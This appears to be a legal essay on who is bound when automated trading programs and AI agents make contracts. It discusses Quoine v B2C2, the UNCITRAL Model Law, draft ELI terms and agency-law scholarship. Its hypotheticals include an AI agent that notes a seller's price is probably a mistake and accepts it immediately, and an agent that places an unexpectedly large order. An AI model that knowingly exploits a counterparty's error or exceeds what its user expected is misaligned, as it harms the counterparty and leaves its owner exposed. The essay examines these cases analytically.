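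On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the Quoter, which lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders. The alert that should have reported this was switched off. The existing orders ran out over the next six days. On the night of April 19, the exchange's software calculated from the nearly empty order list that two customers might not be able to repay ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which eventually came from B2C2's fallback orders.

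In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for more than 3,092 bitcoin. The software sold about 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of one customer, Pulsar, which had only about 13.5 bitcoin.

At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day. B2C2 sued, because Quoine's terms made filled orders irreversible. B2C2 won at trial, and four of the five appeal judges agreed that Quoine had broken its contract.

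### Whose knowledge counts?

Quoine's main defense was that the two customers had made a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew about the mistake. If the other side didn't know but should have, a court can still set the contract aside, but only if that side also behaved unconscionably.

The majority first found no mistake about a term of the contract. They relied on an English case of 1871 in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats, believing they were old. A buyer who merely believes that the oats are old has to keep them, even if the farmer knows what he believes. He can escape the contract only if he thinks the farmer is promising old oats, and the farmer knows that. Quoine's customers had likewise assumed that the exchange would work properly, but nobody had promised them a price near the market rate.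 The programs on both sides of the trades had produced the price by working as designed.

That could have ended the argument, at least for the stricter rule about actual knowledge, but the judges also considered what B2C2 would have known if there had been a relevant mistake. This part of the judgment matters most for AI agents, though it gave a second reason for a result the court had already largely reached.

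Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. Two legal scholars, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, had warned that if only knowledge at the moment of contracting counts, a company that trades by computer can never know of the other side's mistake, however obvious, and can always keep the profit. They also thought it unrealistic to expect a programmer to know about a mistake that hasn't happened yet.

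The Singapore Court of Appeal said that a programmer needn't foresee the exact mistake. The judges asked whether Boonen, when he set the fallback price, knew or should have known that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, and whether he was trying to exploit that. The trial judge had found that he wasn't. Boonen had reduced the price twice for legitimate reasons, from "a very high number" to 50 bitcoin and then to 10, and he hadn't considered in any detail how such a trade might happen.

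The majority also considered anything that the programmer, or anyone running the program, learned before the contract was made. Otherwise a trader could notice that an exchange was malfunctioning, leave its program running and claim to have known nothing when the code was written. But the majority refused to ask what the two sides would have agreed if they had met in person that night, because both had chosen to trade through programs without reserving a right to review the results.

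The majority's reasoning depends on the program being deterministic. Such a program can only do what its programmer has set it to do, so a judge can trace the price it offered back to the person who chose that price and ask him why. The trial judge had also limited his ruling to deterministic programs, and he expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own".

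### If nobody chose the price

Suppose a manufacturer's AI agent mistakenly offers a customer's agent 1,000 printer cartridges at $3 each instead of $30. The customer's agent logs that the price is probably a mistake and accepts at once. If a purchasing clerk had done this, a court would normally treat the clerk's knowledge as the customer's, and the manufacturer could escape the contract.

With the agent, it isn't clear who the programmer is. The engineers who trained the model didn't know about this sale, and the customer's employee only wrote "buy cartridges at a good price." None of them knew about the seller's mistake or intended to exploit one. If a court looks only at what these people knew, the customer can keep the cartridges even though its own log records the mistake.

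A court might well refuse to allow that, perhaps by treating the log as the company's knowledge. But it would have to go beyond the majority's decision in Quoine, because nobody in that case had to consider a program that could recognize a mistake by itself.

Part of the test would still apply. If the employee had written "look for sellers' pricing errors and accept before they notice", she would have planned to exploit a type of mistake, and it wouldn't matter that she never thought of cartridges. Her intention would be easier to prove than Boonen's, because she would have stated it in plain English. The test would also cover an owner who sees from the logs that her agent is about to profit from an error and lets it continue.

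Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have avoided the problem by not relying on the programmer's knowledge. He asked whether any reasonable trader who knew what had happened that night could have thought it was anything but a serious error. Boonen's email showed that he had seen the error immediately. Mance therefore thought the court should set the trades aside. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and companies shouldn't have to accept whatever their computers do when a system has obviously broken down.

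Mance's test would also release the manufacturer from the cartridge sale, whatever kind of software the two companies used. But it would leave anyone who relies on a completed trade uncertain whether the trade will stand. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's program had already sold slightly under a third of the bitcoin on other exchanges. Mance answered that courts could refuse to cancel a deal if cancelling it would harm an innocent third party. He also didn't think Quoine's carelessness should decide the case, since a mouse could have caused the same failure by eating a cable.

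But Mance's test depends on the error being obvious. A price 250 times the market rate is easy to recognize as a mistake because there is a market rate to compare it with. The engineer who arrives in Osaka on Tuesday evening has a poor itinerary, but a reasonable person might have booked it. The test also wouldn't help the owner whose weaker agent sold a broken bike too cheaply in Anthropic's market, because a bad bargain isn't a fundamental error.

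### One rule for both kinds of software

The United Nations has since drafted rules that apply expressly to both kinds of software. UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to governments that December. The Model Law covers any computer system that can act without a person having to review or intervene, whether or not the system is deterministic.

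In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL distinguishes AI systems, which perform actions to achieve preset objectives, from other systems, which perform preset actions. This is close to the difference between open and closed delegation. The drafters recognized the difference but chose the same basic rules for both. They also avoided the word "autonomous" so that nobody would infer that software has a will of its own.

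Under Article 7, the two sides can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. Otherwise, those actions are attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The $3 offer is therefore the manufacturer's, even if a cloud company runs the model and neither company knows why it dropped the zero. The manufacturer can't disown the offer just because the price was unexpected. Article 7 only covers whose action it is, and other law determines what that person owes.

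A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024 without using the Model Law. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay compensation. It found the airline liable for giving misleading information, so the case didn't settle when an AI agent's contract binds its owner. But the airline was held responsible without anyone having to establish how the chatbot had produced its answer.

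Article 8 provides a possible way out of an unexpected deal. The customer couldn't rely on the $3 offer if two conditions were met:

1. The manufacturer could not reasonably have expected its system to make the offer.
2. The customer knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the manufacturer didn't expect it.

Article 8 applies only if the two sides haven't agreed otherwise. UNCITRAL also put it in square brackets so that each country could decide whether to include it, because some participants thought existing contract law was enough and worried that a special rule might interfere with it.

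The owner of an AI agent could have difficulty meeting the first condition, because language models are known to make odd mistakes and the agent's supplier has probably warned its customers about them. The manufacturer might still argue that it expected occasional errors but not a 90% discount. The court's response could depend on how often such agents misprice things by that much.

The second condition raises the same disagreement as Quoine. UNCITRAL says a court can consider what a reasonable person in the customer's situation would have known. If that means a person reading the offer, the manufacturer can get out of the deal, as Mance would want. If it means an employee at home in bed while the agent works, the customer keeps the cartridges. The drafters considered adding a rule about a company's state of mind, which a court might have inferred from the system's design and the circumstances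 in which the company started it. They left the question to judges instead.

A model law has no force until a country enacts it. This one could spread widely, since more than 90 countries have enacted UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce. But that took decades, and most companies that want to use AI agents won't wait that long.

### Agreeing on surprises in advance

Companies can write similar rules into their own contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains terms for this purpose. The European Law Institute (ELI), an association that proposes improvements to European law, is working on them with UNCITRAL. The version of May 28, 2026, is a working draft that the institute's governing bodies haven't approved.

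In 2025 the institute did adopt model rules for the digital assistants that consumers use to make contracts. Those rules are broader than the UN's because they also cover the contract under which a consumer gets her assistant. If the assistant orders the wrong washing machine, she may have one dispute with the shop and another with the company that supplied the assistant. UNCITRAL left the dispute with the supplier of the assistant to other law.

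The draft terms for businesses start from the same rule as Article 7, that each company bears the legal effects of what its system does. They also offer three definitions of an unexpected outcome. Suppose a shoe shop usually orders about 500 pairs at a time, and its supplier contract allows up to 10,000 per order. The shopkeeper tells her agent to "have enough for the holiday", and it orders 5,000.

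| An outcome is unexpected if | Is the order for 5,000 pairs unexpected? |
|---|---|
| It falls outside the limits or purposes in the contract | No, because the contract allows it |
| The two sides couldn't reasonably have expected it from this kind of system | Probably, because the usual order is 500 |
| It departs from the limits or objectives that the user set | That depends on how many pairs are "enough" |

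The third definition works well if the shopkeeper has set a limit of 1,000 pairs, but then an ordinary program could have blocked the order. If she has left the quantity to the agent, the definition gives her and the supplier little guidance. The supplier also can't see her settings, although another draft term would require her to guarantee that those settings match the contract.

The draft offers four ways to deal with such an outcome. The simplest is that an unexpected order doesn't bind the shop. The other three require prompt notice from a shop that wants to get out of the order. Under one of them, the two companies then review the order and may agree to drop it. Under another, the shop can choose to accept the order instead.

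Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner rightly urge companies to choose carefully among these options, because they distribute the risk very differently. A shop that can accept or reject an unexpected order has an advantage when prices are moving, because it can keep the shoes if the price has gone up and send them back if it has gone down. Requiring prompt notice limits this advantage, but then somebody has to look at the orders soon after the agent places them, so the company can't leave its purchasing entirely unreviewed.

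### Is an AI agent an agent in law?

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. The agent can bind the principal to contracts and owes the principal loyalty. American courts have usually treated programs as their users' tools, not agents in this sense, but some scholars want the law to take the resemblance between programs and legal agents more seriously.

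In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) argue against applying agency law directly to software. The law controls human agents partly through incentives and penalties, which they think are the wrong way to control a program. They propose using agency law to identify harms, such as an agent exceeding its authority, and letting engineers work out how to prevent them.

One of their main tools is the API. If an AI agent shops for its owner through a seller's API, the seller's software can reject any request that the API doesn't allow. They also rely on the training that makes models refuse harmful requests. They find that computer scientists have neglected the duty of loyalty and want developers to train agents to avoid conflicts of interest. They want agents to explain their actions so that users can correct or prevent mistakes.

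An API can protect well against an agent ordering a thousand pizzas, because a pizza company can easily limit the size of an order. It offers much less protection if the seller's own agent has to interpret an open request such as the Osaka message.

Loyalty is also a harder problem when the agent belongs to another company. If developers train a travel company's agent to be loyal to its owner, it will favor the travel company. Existing agency law may help. If the travel company has agreed to book trips on the machine maker's behalf and in its name, the company is the machine maker's legal agent. It then owes the machine maker loyalty whether it uses employees or software, and generally may not take a secret commission. A travel company that sells trips on its own account owes no such duty, so the machine maker should find out which kind of contract it has.

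In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt argues that the usual ways of controlling human agents (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) may fail when an agent works at great speed and scale and nobody can interpret its decisions. Desai and Riedl would agree about incentives, but they have more confidence in engineering as a substitute.

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin point out that liability often depends on intent, which today's AI programs lack in the human sense. A company could therefore escape liability by letting software do what an employee would be liable for, and engineering wouldn't fill that gap. Ayres and Balkin propose judging such software by objective standards, such as whether a reasonable person would have acted that way. The cartridge sale has the same gap, and Mance's test for mistakes fills it in much the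 same way.

### A binding contract can still mean bad work

Most of these rules determine whether a company is bound by what its agent agreed to. A company that hires another company's agent often has a different problem. The importer in the customs example doesn't doubt that its contract with the customs company is valid. It wants to know whether the customs company's agent chose the right tariff code and, if not, whether it can get its money back.

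Courts know how to judge open-ended work. English law, for example, generally requires a business that sells a service to use reasonable care and skill. The importer could ask an experienced customs broker to testify that no competent person would have chosen that code. The broker would not need to know anything about language models, which supports the view that existing law can handle such cases.

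But a wrong code doesn't prove a lack of care, because careful people also make mistakes. If specialists get 4% of codes wrong and the agent gets 5% wrong, the customs company may have tested its agent carefully and still misclassified this shipment. The importer would be better off if the customs company had promised to pay for every wrong code, but that promise would probably cost extra.

The importer may also need to know why the agent chose the tariff code. In Quoine, the judges could trace the price to Boonen, who explained in court why he had chosen it. Nobody at the customs company chose the code, and neither running the agent again nor reading its written reasoning would reliably show why the agent chose it. The company's instructions to the agent would be more useful evidence, especially if they prioritized speed over accuracy, but the importer would have to obtain them.

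UNCITRAL acknowledged when drafting the Model Law that it can be hard to explain what an AI system did or to trace it to what a particular company wanted. It considered requiring companies to disclose information about their systems but left this to other laws. It notes that the information may be unavailable even to the companies that made the contract, for example when an outside supplier runs the system and has a right to keep its workings secret. The SCHUFA ruling doesn't help companies get this information either, because it concerned rights that belong to people, not companies.

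An importer that expects disputes should therefore negotiate access to the agent's logs and instructions before the first shipment. Even with that access, a single wrong code costs the importer about $2,000, and a broker could easily charge more than that to testify.
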